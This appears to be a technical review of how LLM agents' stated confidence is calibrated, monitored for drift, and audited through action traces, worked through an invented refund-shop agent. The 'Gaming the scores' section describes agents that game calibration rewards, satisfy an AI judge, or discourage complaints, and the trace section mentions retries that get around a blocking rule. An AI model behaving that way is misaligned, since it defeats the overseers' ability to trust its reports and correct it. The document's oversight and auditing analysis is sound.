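On ALFWorld, the step number predicted a run's outcome much better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.755 compared with 0.533 for the Qwen3.5-9B runs. Successful runs tend to finish early, while failing ones continue toward the step limit. Runs on the easiest type of task averaged 16.3 steps and succeeded 96.7% of the time, while runs on the hardest averaged 46.1 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. The running product of step confidences also predicted outcomes well, with an AUROC of 0.732, probably for the same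 reason. A product of probabilities can only stay level or fall as a run continues, so it partly reflects the number of steps.

Llama's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, far below chance. Its mean confidence, inferred from the signed gaps, rose from about 0.6 in the first ten steps to at least 0.83 in the last ten, when most of the remaining runs were heading for failure. This rise may explain the low AUROC. A supervisor who stopped the runs with the lowest confidence would have done worse than one who chose at random.

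On ALFWorld, the agents also stated their confidence in each step, and it was too low throughout. For Qwen3.5-9B, the signed gap for steps was −0.311 near the end of the run, while the gap for the whole task was +0.420. Evaluators therefore have to check step and whole-task forecasts separately.

Some late warnings would not have helped. In the ALFWorld runs that contained a wrong step, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama. On average, both models were more than 84% confident in that step. They later recovered from the error in about six runs out of ten, but at most one in ten of these runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to recovery, which left too few steps to finish the task.

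These experiments cover only a few configurations. Three of the four models are open and have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and all the tasks are benchmarks with clear right answers. The one frontier model attempted only the short task. On that task, 201 of the 300 Qwen2.5-32B runs had exactly three steps, which leaves little variation in run length to study. The models and sampling settings also differed between tasks, so the task alone may not explain the differences in results. Lin and colleagues did not test trained whole-run estimators, such as the one from Zhang and colleagues, which might have done better.

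### What recalibration leaves unrepaired

Isotonic recalibration replaces the agent's stated confidence with the success rate observed in past runs at that confidence level. It smooths these rates so that a higher stated confidence never gets a lower corrected value. On HotpotQA, it reduced Qwen2.5-32B's TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, which looks close to perfect calibration.

Recalibration did not remove the late errors in the HotpotQA table. The gap almost disappeared at step 3, but it hardly changed at step 4 and grew at steps 5 and 6. The first three steps supply 855 of the 954 forecasts, so they largely determine the correction. The correction also treats a confidence of 0.6 the same at steps 1 and 5, although it means different things at each. In the invented refund example, recalibration would change nothing because the agent's confidence of 0.75 already matches the pooled success rate.

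Recalibration cannot improve the ranking either, except by creating ties. Llama's TC-ECE on ALFWorld fell from 0.650 to less than 0.001, and its AUROC rose from 0.293 to 0.498. The AUROC rose because the correction changed nearly every forecast to 0.110, the share of forecasts that belonged to successful runs. The Brier score of 0.098 is what a constant forecast of 0.110 would get. Judged by TC-ECE alone, this would be the best of the four forecasting methods compared, even though its forecasts did not separate successful runs from failed ones.

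Recalibrating on 25 labelled HotpotQA runs reduced TC-ECE in about three-quarters of the trials, and recalibrating on 200 almost always did. More labels did not improve the ranking. A team could reduce the calibration gaps at late steps by fitting separate corrections for early and late steps, or by adding the step number to the correction model. Both methods need enough long runs with known outcomes, and in the HotpotQA data only 15 runs reached step 6, of which two succeeded.

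### Larger models and longer runs

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five bigger open models, with 27 billion to one trillion parameters, on research questions that allowed up to 80 tool calls. They asked the models to state their confidence at every step. At the last step, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85, better than any of the scores based on token probabilities. Halfway through the run, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60. At 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70, and combining several signals did not help.

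They attribute this to agents often changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, agents changed approach at least once in 87% of runs and 8.5 times per run on average. Confidence stated before such a change refers to a line of search that the agent later abandons. Before the last change, confidence had almost no correlation with the outcome, below 0.15 in every setting. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. The pattern also held among questions of similar difficulty.

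Li and colleagues place their checkpoints at fractions of the finished run, which a live supervisor could not do. This is unlikely to explain the weak early results, since the leak described above made a predictor look better. Kaddour and colleagues, however, found that asking about coding tasks after the run instead of before it did not improve ranking, so the benefit of waiting may depend on the kind of work.

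For research questions, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. In their tests, this worked better than interrupting the agent. The refund shop cannot follow this advice once its agent has issued a refund.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

A forecast can have a high AUROC because it identifies hard tasks, attempts that are going wrong, or both. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens during each attempt and forecasts only the task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, so its AUROC is 0.90. Within either task, its AUROC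 is 0.50 because it gives every attempt the same forecast.

In general, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average,

A_pooled = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_across,

where A_within compares successes and failures by the same model on the same task, A_across compares all other pairs, and w is the share of pairs of the first kind. In the datasets they studied, w was below 0.0007. If a monitor went from guessing to perfect accuracy within each task, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004.

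The following results come from 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models.

| What the predictor sees | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Only the failure rate of the same model on the same task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Signs that an attempt was failing emerged slowly. The later rows exclude runs that ended early, which could distort the trend, but within-task AUROC also rose when the researchers followed only runs that lasted at least ten turns. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 even after twenty turns. Across 17 models in another dataset, failures were harder to predict for the more capable models, although those models also differed in other ways.

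These monitors used the agents' behavior or internal states and did not ask agents how confident they were. For stated confidence, Hathidara separates recognizing hard tasks from recognizing failing attempts by comparing only attempts at the same task and the same step number. This keeps task difficulty and elapsed time from affecting the comparison. On ALFWorld, as described earlier, training improved recognition of hard tasks but did not detectably improve recognition of failing attempts.

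The distinction affects what a company can do with a forecast. In a simulation based on recorded runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping doubtful runs early increased the number of tasks solved only if within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the computing budget. Monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. Using estimated difficulty to choose which tasks to attempt worked much better. In one setting, the agent solved 162 tasks this way, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn on the same budget. However, the simulation assumed that the average amount of computing each task needed was known in advance, which would rarely be true of new work.

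Difficulty is often predictable from the task itself. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, predicted success on coding tasks with an AUROC of 0.863 without looking at any runs. Some predictors describe the correct solution, such as how many separate places in the code it changes, so a company could not use the full model on an unsolved task. Across 45,769 tasks, the agent succeeded on every attempt in 49.8% and failed on every attempt in 32.5%. The remaining 17.7% had mixed results, and only such tasks can show whether a forecast recognizes a failing attempt.

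The refund shop can already test whether the agent's confidence helps the reviewer find difficult requests. To test whether it also helps identify bad attempts, the shop would have to run each saved request several times in a test copy of its systems, where no money moves. If refunds resembled these coding tasks, only about 177 of 1,000 saved requests would have both successful and failed attempts.

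## Tracking calibration over time and raising alarms

The refund agent's calibration figures for March may not hold in later months, because the agent, the requests and the customers can all change. The shop therefore has to keep comparing the agent's confidence with outcomes. It also needs a rule, written in advance, for when a difference between them is large enough to act on.

### What makes calibration drift

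The shop's own changes cause some of the drift. If the order tool starts returning prices without tax, the agent will pay wrong amounts while still reporting 0.95 confidence. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise documenting every change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. If an agent stores lessons from past work, they also advise treating each update to those lessons as a new version.

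Calibration can also drift when the mix of cases changes, even if the system stays the same. Suppose that 80% of the runs at 0.95 in March were claims for damaged goods, of which 90% stood, and 20% were claims for late delivery, of which 70% stood, so that 86% stood overall. If a postal strike raises the share of late-delivery claims to half, the success rate at 0.95 falls to 80%. The signed gap there grows from 9 points to 15, although the agent handles each kind of claim as before.

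Customers may also adapt to the agent. Once word spreads that a photo of a cracked kettle brings an immediate refund, more people will send one dishonestly, and the photo will no longer justify high confidence. A new checker who is stricter than her predecessor can make the agent seem to drift by failing decisions that her predecessor would have passed. To test for this, the shop can ask her to relabel some of the March files.

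Many changes are harmless. For example, a busy December needs no alarm if the signed gap stays at its usual level. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor should raise an alarm for a real loss of accuracy or calibration, but not for harmless shifts in the inputs. *WATCH* (2025) proposes a monitor that adapts to mild shifts, detects harmful ones quickly and helps find their cause.

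### A monitoring plan

The shop could fix the following plan before it starts.

| Element | Invented plan for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Reference period | March, once all its outcomes are known |
| Groups to follow separately | Confidence value, kind of request, system version |
| Sampling rate | 30 runs a day, drawn at random from all runs |
| Statistic | Confidence minus outcome, averaged or accumulated |
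| Change worth detecting | A rise of five points in the signed gap |
| Alarm rule | A fixed limit on a chart or a sequential test |

Tracking each kind of claim separately would have shown that the postal strike changed the mix of claims but not the success rate for each kind. But each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

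### Sample size and delay

If the agent's confidence stays the same, a five-point fall in the success rate raises the signed gap by five points. To detect such a departure from an expected rate p, the shop needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

outcomes, where d is the departure, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detection. With p = 0.79 and d = 0.05, n is about 520. The 0.95 group, where 86% of decisions stood, needs about 380 outcomes of its own, and the 0.50 group needs about 750.

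The formula treats 79% as exact, but the shop estimated it from a sample. Comparing two samples of equal size requires about 1,040 outcomes in each.

At 30 runs a day, the shop takes just over 17 days to draw 520 runs, then waits another 30 days for the last outcomes. If the success rate drops on 1 May, the shop can run the test around 17 June. By then the agent has handled nearly 16,000 requests since the drop and made almost 800 more bad decisions than it would have at the old rate. Doubling the sample to 60 runs a day would bring the test forward by only nine days, because most of the delay is the 30-day wait for outcomes.

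A month without an alarm doesn't prove that calibration held. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that a claim of negligible change needs its own test, in which the 90% interval for the change must lie entirely within limits set beforehand. If two monthly audits like March's give the same success rate, the interval runs from −2.7 to +2.7 points, so the shop can rule out a five-point change. If the second rate is three points lower, the interval for the fall runs from 0.3 to 5.7 points, so the shop can't rule out a five-point fall.

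### Why daily checks need a different test

An ordinary test with a threshold of p = 0.05 has a 5% false-alarm rate if the analyst looks once, at a sample size chosen in advance. A manager who looks every morning and reacts to the first result below 0.05 faces a higher rate, because each look can produce another false alarm. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports a simulation in which 100 such looks at data with no real effect produced a false alarm in 37.6% of studies. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the rate approaches 100% if the checking continues indefinitely.

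The shop could plan a few looks and use a stricter limit at each. With one look halfway and one at the end, limits of about p < 0.005 and p < 0.048 keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. This works only if nobody adds a look. A single test at the end can miss biases that cancel out over the period. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster whose errors reverse direction halfway through the year. Her forecasts look calibrated over the full year, although they are biased in both halves.

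### A CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until they become too large to ignore. For each sampled run, the shop takes confidence minus outcome and subtracts the reference gap of 0.0525 and an allowance of half the change it wants to detect:

U_t = max(0, U_{t−1} + c_t − Y_t − 0.0525 − 0.025).

A success at 0.95 lowers the total by about 0.13, and a failure raises it by about 0.87. While the agent performs as it did in March, the total falls by an average of 0.025 per run, but never below zero. If the success rate drops by five points, the total rises by an average of 0.025 per run. A second chart with the signs reversed can detect growing underconfidence.

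The alarm limit determines how often the chart gives a false alarm and how long it takes to detect a real drop. With a limit of 15, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm per 12,000 outcomes, or a little over a year of sampling. The chart would detect a five-point drop after about 480 outcomes on average and a ten-point drop after about 190, plus the 30 days in each case. The shop must enter runs in the order they took place, after their deadlines, because early reversals entered on their own would set off the alarm.

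Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, developed a version for forecasts that are calibrated at the start. The shop would therefore use its corrected values, such as 0.86 in place of 0.95. Each outcome adds

W = ln(probability of the outcome if calibration has changed / its probability if it has not)

to the total, which again can't fall below zero. To watch for a halving of the odds of success, the shop compares 0.86 with 0.75. A failure then adds 0.56, and a success subtracts 0.13. Where the corrected confidence is 0.60, a failure adds only 0.36 because it is less surprising.

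Franck and colleagues set the limit by simulation. At each time point, they generate thousands of outcomes, assuming the current forecasts are right, and choose a limit that only a small share of the simulated totals exceed. The limit therefore adjusts when the mix of easy and hard cases changes. In their tests, the chart raised a false alarm about every 205 to 235 time points, close to the intended 200. When the odds were halved, it took an average of 38 time points to raise an alarm with one outcome per time point, and 19 with three. Halving the odds would take the refund agent from 79% to 65%, a much larger drop than five percentage points. The simulated forecasts were also spread evenly between 0 and 1, unlike those of most agents.

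### E-values

An e-value measures evidence as the result of a bet. Someone who doubts the forecasts starts with one euro and bets against them at odds that are fair if they are calibrated. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, give a form that uses confidence minus outcome, like the first CUSUM chart. Each run multiplies the stake by

E = 1 + λ(P − Y),

where P is the calibrated probability of success and λ is the size of the bet, which the bettor must choose before seeing the outcome.

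For simplicity, suppose P is 0.79 for every run and λ is 0.30, which is close to the best bet against a five-point drop. Each success multiplies the stake by 0.937, and each failure multiplies it by 1.237. After 100 runs, the stake shrinks to about 0.51 euros if 21 fail, as expected, but grows to about 6.20 euros if 30 fail.

If the forecasts are calibrated, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. The shop can therefore check the stake every day and raise an alarm at 20 euros, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. With four groups, it can raise an alarm when any group's stake reaches 80 euros and keep the combined false-alarm rate at most 5%.

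This freedom means the bettor needs about 600 outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting the five-point drop, whereas a one-sided test with a single look needs about 430. A long period of good calibration also slows detection. After 1,000 outcomes at 79%, the stake has typically shrunk to about a tenth of a cent, and it then takes nearly 1,400 outcomes at 74% to reach 20 euros. The shop could start a new bet each month, but each one has its own 5% risk of a false alarm. A CUSUM chart avoids the slow recovery because it can't fall below zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm.

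The e-value curve is informative even when it stays below the limit. According to *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023), a rising e-value indicates a period of miscalibration, while a falling one suggests either that the forecasts are calibrated or that the type of error has changed.

The 30-day window weakens the guarantee. By the time the shop learns how one refund turned out, thousands more are pending, and a single fault, such as a wrong price list, may have caused errors in many of them. Arnold and colleagues warn that results may depend on one another for forecasts more than one period ahead. For this reason, *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) combines e-values differently for longer horizons and treats its one-step-ahead test as valid at any time. The shop should check whether a cluster of failures has one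 cause before it treats a high e-value as strong evidence.

### Signals that arrive before the outcomes

Some information arrives within days. The reviewer accepts or overturns flagged proposals the same day, and a checker could apply the refund rules to audited files the next morning instead of on day 30. The shop can also count early reversals, provided it compares decisions of the same age. Suppose it reversed 4% of March decisions within a week of making them, but 6% of the decisions from one week in May. With more than 2,300 decisions a week, chance is unlikely to explain the increase. The shop would detect the change about two weeks after it began, although it would still miss overpayments that customers don't report.

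A rise in retries, tool errors or unusually long runs is also a reason to investigate. Pan, Hong and Xie also suggest tracking the agent's results on a fixed set of test cases. If the results get worse, the cause is probably in the system rather than a change in the mix of requests.

A change in the distribution of confidence is visible at once and is a reason to label more runs quickly, but it can't show whether accuracy rose or fell. If a new model reports 0.95 in 8,000 runs and 0.85 in 2,000, the shop can use the March success rates to predict that 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.78 = 84.4% of decisions will stand, up from 79%. But this assumes that decisions reported at 0.95 still stand 86% of the time, which is what the shop needs to find out. The new model may be more confident without being more accurate.

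### Responding to an alarm

Franck and colleagues suggest asking whether someone updated the model without recalibrating it, whether the conditions of use have changed, and whether new kinds of cases have appeared. The shop should look for mistakes in its labels at the same time.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The labels or the sample contain an error | Correct them and recompute the chart |
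| Success rates changed, but confidence still ranks the runs as well as before | Recalibrate on recent outcomes |
| One kind of request got worse | Send that kind to the reviewer |
| The drop began with a new model, prompt or tool | Roll back the change |
| Errors are costly and the cause is unknown | Stop unsupervised payments |

The response should also depend on the possible harm. Pan, Hong and Xie describe a scale of responses, from extra logging, to pausing the agent and asking a person to confirm, to blocking the action or isolating the system.

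Recalibration takes time because the shop needs outcomes from after the change, and its newest outcomes are a month old. Meanwhile, it may have to lower the agent's permissions. At the costs assumed earlier (5 euros for a review and 30 for a bad decision), a review pays for itself when the chance of failure is above 16.7%. A five-point drop would raise the failure rate at 0.95 from 14% to 19%. All 5,000 of those requests would then justify a review, but the reviewer has time for only 1,000 cases a month. The shop could let the agent act alone only where a mistake costs less than 20 euros, which puts the break-even point at 25% or higher. The agent could then continue with small refunds while the reviewer handles larger ones.

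### Predicting failure and preventing it

A company might also want an alarm within a single run, so that software can step in when the agent seems about to fail. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Intervention Paradox: Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*. They used a small model, the critic, trained to predict failure, which had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The software could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

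| Task and agent | Success without the critic | Best result with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

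The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway. An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also spoil one that would have succeeded. If p is the failure rate without interventions, r the share of failures they rescue and d the share of successes they spoil, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only when p > d/(r + d).

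Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 for Qwen on HotPotQA, and all gave a lower success rate than leaving the agent alone. Random interventions at the critic's usual rate gave 49% success, close to the critic's 51% at the 0.6 threshold, so most of the damage came from interrupting the agent at all. In nearly all the spoiled runs, the critic stepped in during the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. Even perfect prediction would have raised success on HotPotQA by only 4 to 8 points, while running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11.

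Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention. In their ALFWorld pilot, the failure rate was 89%, above the 82% threshold implied by r = 12% and d = 56%, and the full test showed a gain. But at a success rate of 11%, one pass through 50 tasks yields only five or six successes, too few to estimate d reliably. The study also tested only three agents and used a small critic, with 0.6 billion parameters, and newer agents may cope better with interruptions. The critic's test set had only 21 tasks, so part of its high AUROC may come from distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones.

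Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found this pattern in coding agents. They trained predictors on runs in which seven models each tried 500 software problems once. The predictors had an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how often other models failed the same problem had an AUROC of 0.92. Combining this score with the model's identity and then adding the predictors gave no measurable improvement over the score and identity alone.

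The right response to a failure depends on its cause. A retry can fix an attempt that failed by chance, a stronger model can help if the current one is too weak, and a very hard problem should go to a person. In Shi and Assunção's data, 45% of failures came on problems that none of the seven models solved. They cite an earlier system whose restarts raised the success rate by only 0.2 points. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that the same system cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4%, so stopping a run early may save money even when it rescues few tasks.

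Checking a run after every step also means repeated looks, which raise the chance of a false alarm. *E-valuator* (2025), which applies e-values to scores within a run, notes that calibrating the scores isn't enough to control false alarms.

For the refund agent, suppose that an automatic "check this again" message would correct 20% of bad decisions and spoil 10% of good ones. The message would then correct more decisions than it spoils only if the failure rate is above a threshold of 0.10/0.30, or 33%. At a confidence of 0.70, where 30% of decisions fail, it would correct 90 of the month's decisions and spoil 105. At 0.50, where 40% fail, it would correct 80 and spoil 60. The shop can learn the two rates only by sending the message in a random half of cases and comparing the outcomes.

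### Gaming the scores

A team can meet a calibration target without improving the agent. The easiest way is to move the agent's forecasts toward the base rate, which ends in the constant forecast again. The shop can guard against this by also setting a target for the number of bad decisions the reviewer finds.

A team can also improve its calibration figures by giving the agent easier tasks. If the team stops giving the agent late-delivery claims, the success rate at a confidence of 0.95 rises from 86% to 90%. If it adds 10,000 order-status questions, all of which the agent answers correctly at a confidence of 0.99, ECE falls from 0.0725 to about 0.041. In both cases the agent handles refunds exactly as before. To prevent this, the shop can fix the list of eligible requests in advance, count those that the agent declines or passes on, and weight the results to the March mix of requests.

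Training on the monitored score is harder to detect. The squared-error reward described earlier makes honest forecasts the best policy for a given chance of success, but it doesn't reward success. An agent can earn the maximum by making a decision certain to fail and reporting zero confidence, so the training also has to reward good decisions. If the labels come from an AI judge, the agent may learn to write files that the judge accepts, and if they come from complaints, it may learn to discourage customers from complaining.

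The shop should therefore keep the audit labels out of training and choose the audited runs only after the agent has acted. It should also record every alarm and every change to the reference period. Otherwise a team could add each new drop to the reference period, and the chart would raise no alarms while the agent got steadily worse.

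## Deciding what a complete trace must contain

Whether a trace is complete depends on the question people use it to answer. To settle the kettle customer's complaint about the amount, the shop needs only the payment details. If a manager asks whether the agent was allowed to pay her, the shop also needs the refund rules in force that day and the limit on what the agent could pay on its own. No log can hold the details needed for every question that might come up, so the shop first has to list the actions that matter and then the details it needs about each one.

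### Listing the actions and the fields

Nian and colleagues let each company specify its own policy-relevant actions, and they keep that list separate from any particular set of rules. The shop should write its list before anyone looks at the log. Otherwise staff will tend to list only what the log already contains, and coverage will be 100% even if the log is missing important actions. For the refund agent, the list would include identity checks, order lookups, payment requests, payments, human approvals and emails to customers. It should also include payment requests that the software blocked, even though no money moved.

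The shop then chooses the fields it requires for each action. This invented entry is for a refund of 240 euros.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and request identifiers | R-51907, request 2 | Whether two entries describe one payment or two |
| Who asked | Customer 8841, by web form | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Authority | Refund rules, version 12 | Whether the rules allowed the action |
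| Agent and version | Refund agent 3.4 | Which system acted |
| Arguments | Pay 240 euros to the original card | What the agent tried to do |
| Result | Paid, with a transaction number | What happened |
| Time | 9 March 2026, 15:43:10 | The order of events |
| Approver | Reviewer 17 | Who agreed to it, if anyone had to |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an auditor needs the identifiers. An agent sends the same payment instruction twice, and the transcript contains two messages and two replies. The auditor usually can't tell from the transcript alone whether the first request reached the payment service or whether the service carried it out. If each request has its own identifier and each payment its own transaction number, the auditor can count the payments.

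OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, already requires four of the table's eight fields in logs of security-critical actions that an agent takes proactively. The requirement, as quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), lists the approver's identity, the time, the parameters and the outcome.

A filled-in field is not always good evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers approvals that only the audited company records. The shop's log could show an approval for the 240 euros even if nobody approved the payment and the software wrote the entry by itself, so an outside auditor needs some independent record of the approval. A missing permission for an action counts against the shop only if the list of permissions is complete for the period.

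### Six metrics for one refund

Suppose the shop has added a rule that a person must approve any payment above 200 euros. A customer returns a faulty coffee machine that cost 240 euros, and the run contains seven policy-relevant actions:

1. The agent checks the customer's identity.
2. It looks up the order.
3. It requests a payment of 260 euros, and the software blocks the request because it includes 20 euros for delivery, which the rules don't cover.
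4. It tries again with 240 euros, and the software holds the request for the reviewer.
5. The reviewer approves it.
6. The payment service pays 240 euros.
7. The agent emails the customer.

Three logs of this run could differ in which actions and fields they include. The first lists the name of every action and nothing else. The second is a debugging trace that keeps only the four tool calls that succeeded (the identity check, the order lookup, the payment and the email), with their identifiers, agent version, arguments, results and times. The third includes all seven actions, with every field except the approver.

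Nian and colleagues define metrics that bring out the differences. Let S be the set of policy-relevant actions that took place, F(s) the fields required for action s, and R(s) the fields about s that an auditor can recover from the whole record, even if they are spread over several entries. The action coverage rate is

ACR = (number of actions in S for which R(s) is not empty) / |S|.

Record fidelity looks only at the covered actions, C, and averages the share of required fields that survive:

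RF = (1/|C|) × Σ |F(s) ∩ R(s)| / |F(s)|.

In the original definition, F(s) contains only the fields needed to reconstruct what the action did to the outside world. The shop uses a stricter definition here that includes all eight fields.

Two metrics concern the phases of a run, which are stretches of consecutive steps of the same kind. The refund has six phases: the checks (two actions), the blocked request, the retry, the approval, the payment and the email. An auditor has observed a phase if the record shows that it happened and what kind it was.

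Lifecycle phase coverage = phases observed / phases that took place.

Gap burden = total size of the unobserved phases, in steps or in time.

The structural policy decidability rate applies to rules that a machine can check from the record:

SPDR = rules that the auditor can decide from the record / all rules.

The shop has six such rules. A refund may not exceed the price of the order. The email must state the amount paid. A payment above 200 euros needs approval first. After a block, the agent may not resend the same request. Only trained reviewers may approve payments, and nobody may approve a refund on their own order.

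Finally, attribution completeness is the share of actions for which the record preserves the whole chain of responsibility:

AC = actions with a complete chain / |S|.

The chain leads from whoever or whatever carried out the action back to the person who first asked for it. For the 240 euros, it leads from the payment service through the reviewer and the agent to the customer.

| Metric | Bare list | Debugging trace | Detailed log without approvers |
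|---|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | 7/7 = 100% | 4/7 = 57% | 7/7 = 100% |
| Record fidelity | 0/8 = 0% | 5/8 = 63% | 7/8 = 88% |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | 4/6 = 67% | 3/6 = 50% | 6/6 = 100% |
| Gap burden | 2 steps | 3 steps | 0 |
| Rules decidable | 0/6 = 0% | 2/6 = 33% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Attribution completeness | 0/7 = 0% | 0/7 = 0% | 5/7 = 71% |

The bare list has perfect coverage and no fidelity. Adding the time to every entry would only raise fidelity to 12.5%. The list contains two payment requests in a row, but an auditor can't tell whether the second was a retry or a duplicate, so neither phase counts as observed.

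The debugging trace is more misleading because it looks like a complete record of an uneventful refund, in which the agent checks the customer and the order, pays the refund and sends an email. Nian and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent sends an email after a policy check blocked its first version and a person approved the second. Without a record of the block, the revision and the approval, an auditor can't tell a clean run from one in which the agent tried again to get around a rule.

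Gap burden depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. If the reviewer took 40 minutes to respond, the three missing steps might account for 41 of the run's 43 minutes. Nian and colleagues therefore ask each company to choose one unit and keep to it. They also acknowledge that an auditor may be unable to tell whether a phase never happened or went unrecorded. The software can make this clearer by logging a marker at the start and end of each phase.

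Coverage and fidelity can move in opposite directions. Suppose the debugging trace also included an entry for the blocked request that recorded only the time. Coverage would rise from 57% to 71%, but fidelity would fall from 63% to 53%, even though the auditor would know more. A team that reported only fidelity could therefore improve its figure by deleting entries with little detail.

Averaging coverage rates over many runs can also mislead, because a run with no policy-relevant actions has a rate of 100% by convention. If half of the runs had no such actions and the log covered half of the actions in each of the others, the average rate would be 75%. The shop should instead divide the total number of logged actions by the total number of actions over all runs, which gives 50%. The example assumes that the true number of actions is known, but in practice the shop has to estimate it from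 other records.

### What one missing field does to the rules

The detailed log lacks only one field in eight, but an auditor can't use it to check either of the rules about who may approve a payment. Nian and colleagues prove a general result: if a rule requires a certain field, and none of the entries that bear on the rule contains it, the auditor can't decide whether the system complied, no matter how many entries there are. Even with a million runs in this format, the shop couldn't show that a trained reviewer had approved any of the payments.

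No one can restore a missing field later unless the information was recorded elsewhere. If the shop starts recording approvers in June, it still cannot check the March payments. It should therefore test its rules on a few sample entries before the agent goes live.

The share of decidable rules also depends on which rules the shop counts. If the shop wrote ten more rules about approvers, the share for the detailed log would fall from 4/6 to 4/16, or 25%, with no change to the log. A company could also raise its share by adding rules that are decidable from any log, so readers need the list of rules alongside the percentage.

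An automatic checker should report "undecidable" as a separate result. If it treats an approval missing from the trace as a violation, it will flag agents that did nothing wrong. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test on recorded runs in which generic rules caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, because the traces lacked approvals and timestamps. Treating a missing approval as compliance would hide real violations.

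Some rules are hard to decide even when the trace contains every field. The decidability metric covers only rules with a mechanical test, such as "a payment above 200 euros needs approval first", and excludes rules that call for a judgment about meaning, such as "the agent should not reveal anything that could identify the customer". A company with many rules of the second kind could score 100% on decidability even though it remains hard to tell whether its agent followed them.

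### Traces built for debugging

Developers often keep traces like the debugging trace in the example. They need to know which tool call failed and what it returned, but seldom who had the right to order it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that traces serve debugging before accountability. A history of tool calls may omit who authorized an action and under which policy.

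They examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each one, they asked which safeguards a reader could clearly see.

| Feature | Documents in which it was clearly visible |
|---|---|
| Software that controls the agent's use of tools | 40 |
| Monitoring traces | 37 |
| Where a person or policy can stop the agent | 6 |
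| A check on the result that is independent of the agent | 4 |
| Recovery after a mistake | 2 |
| A way for affected people to challenge an action | 1 |

Companies may have controls they don't describe publicly, so the counts can't show how common these safeguards are. The low counts are more striking because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, but that choice also makes the sample less representative.

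*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, which found that only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. The other 72% don't necessarily lack such records, because they would include any organization that could do this in most of its environments but not all.

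The record is harder to assemble when several agents work together. Suppose one agent reads the customer's message, another decides on the refund and a third pays it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that no single log then contains the whole decision. Each agent needs to pass on an identifier for the original request so that the shop can reliably join the three logs.

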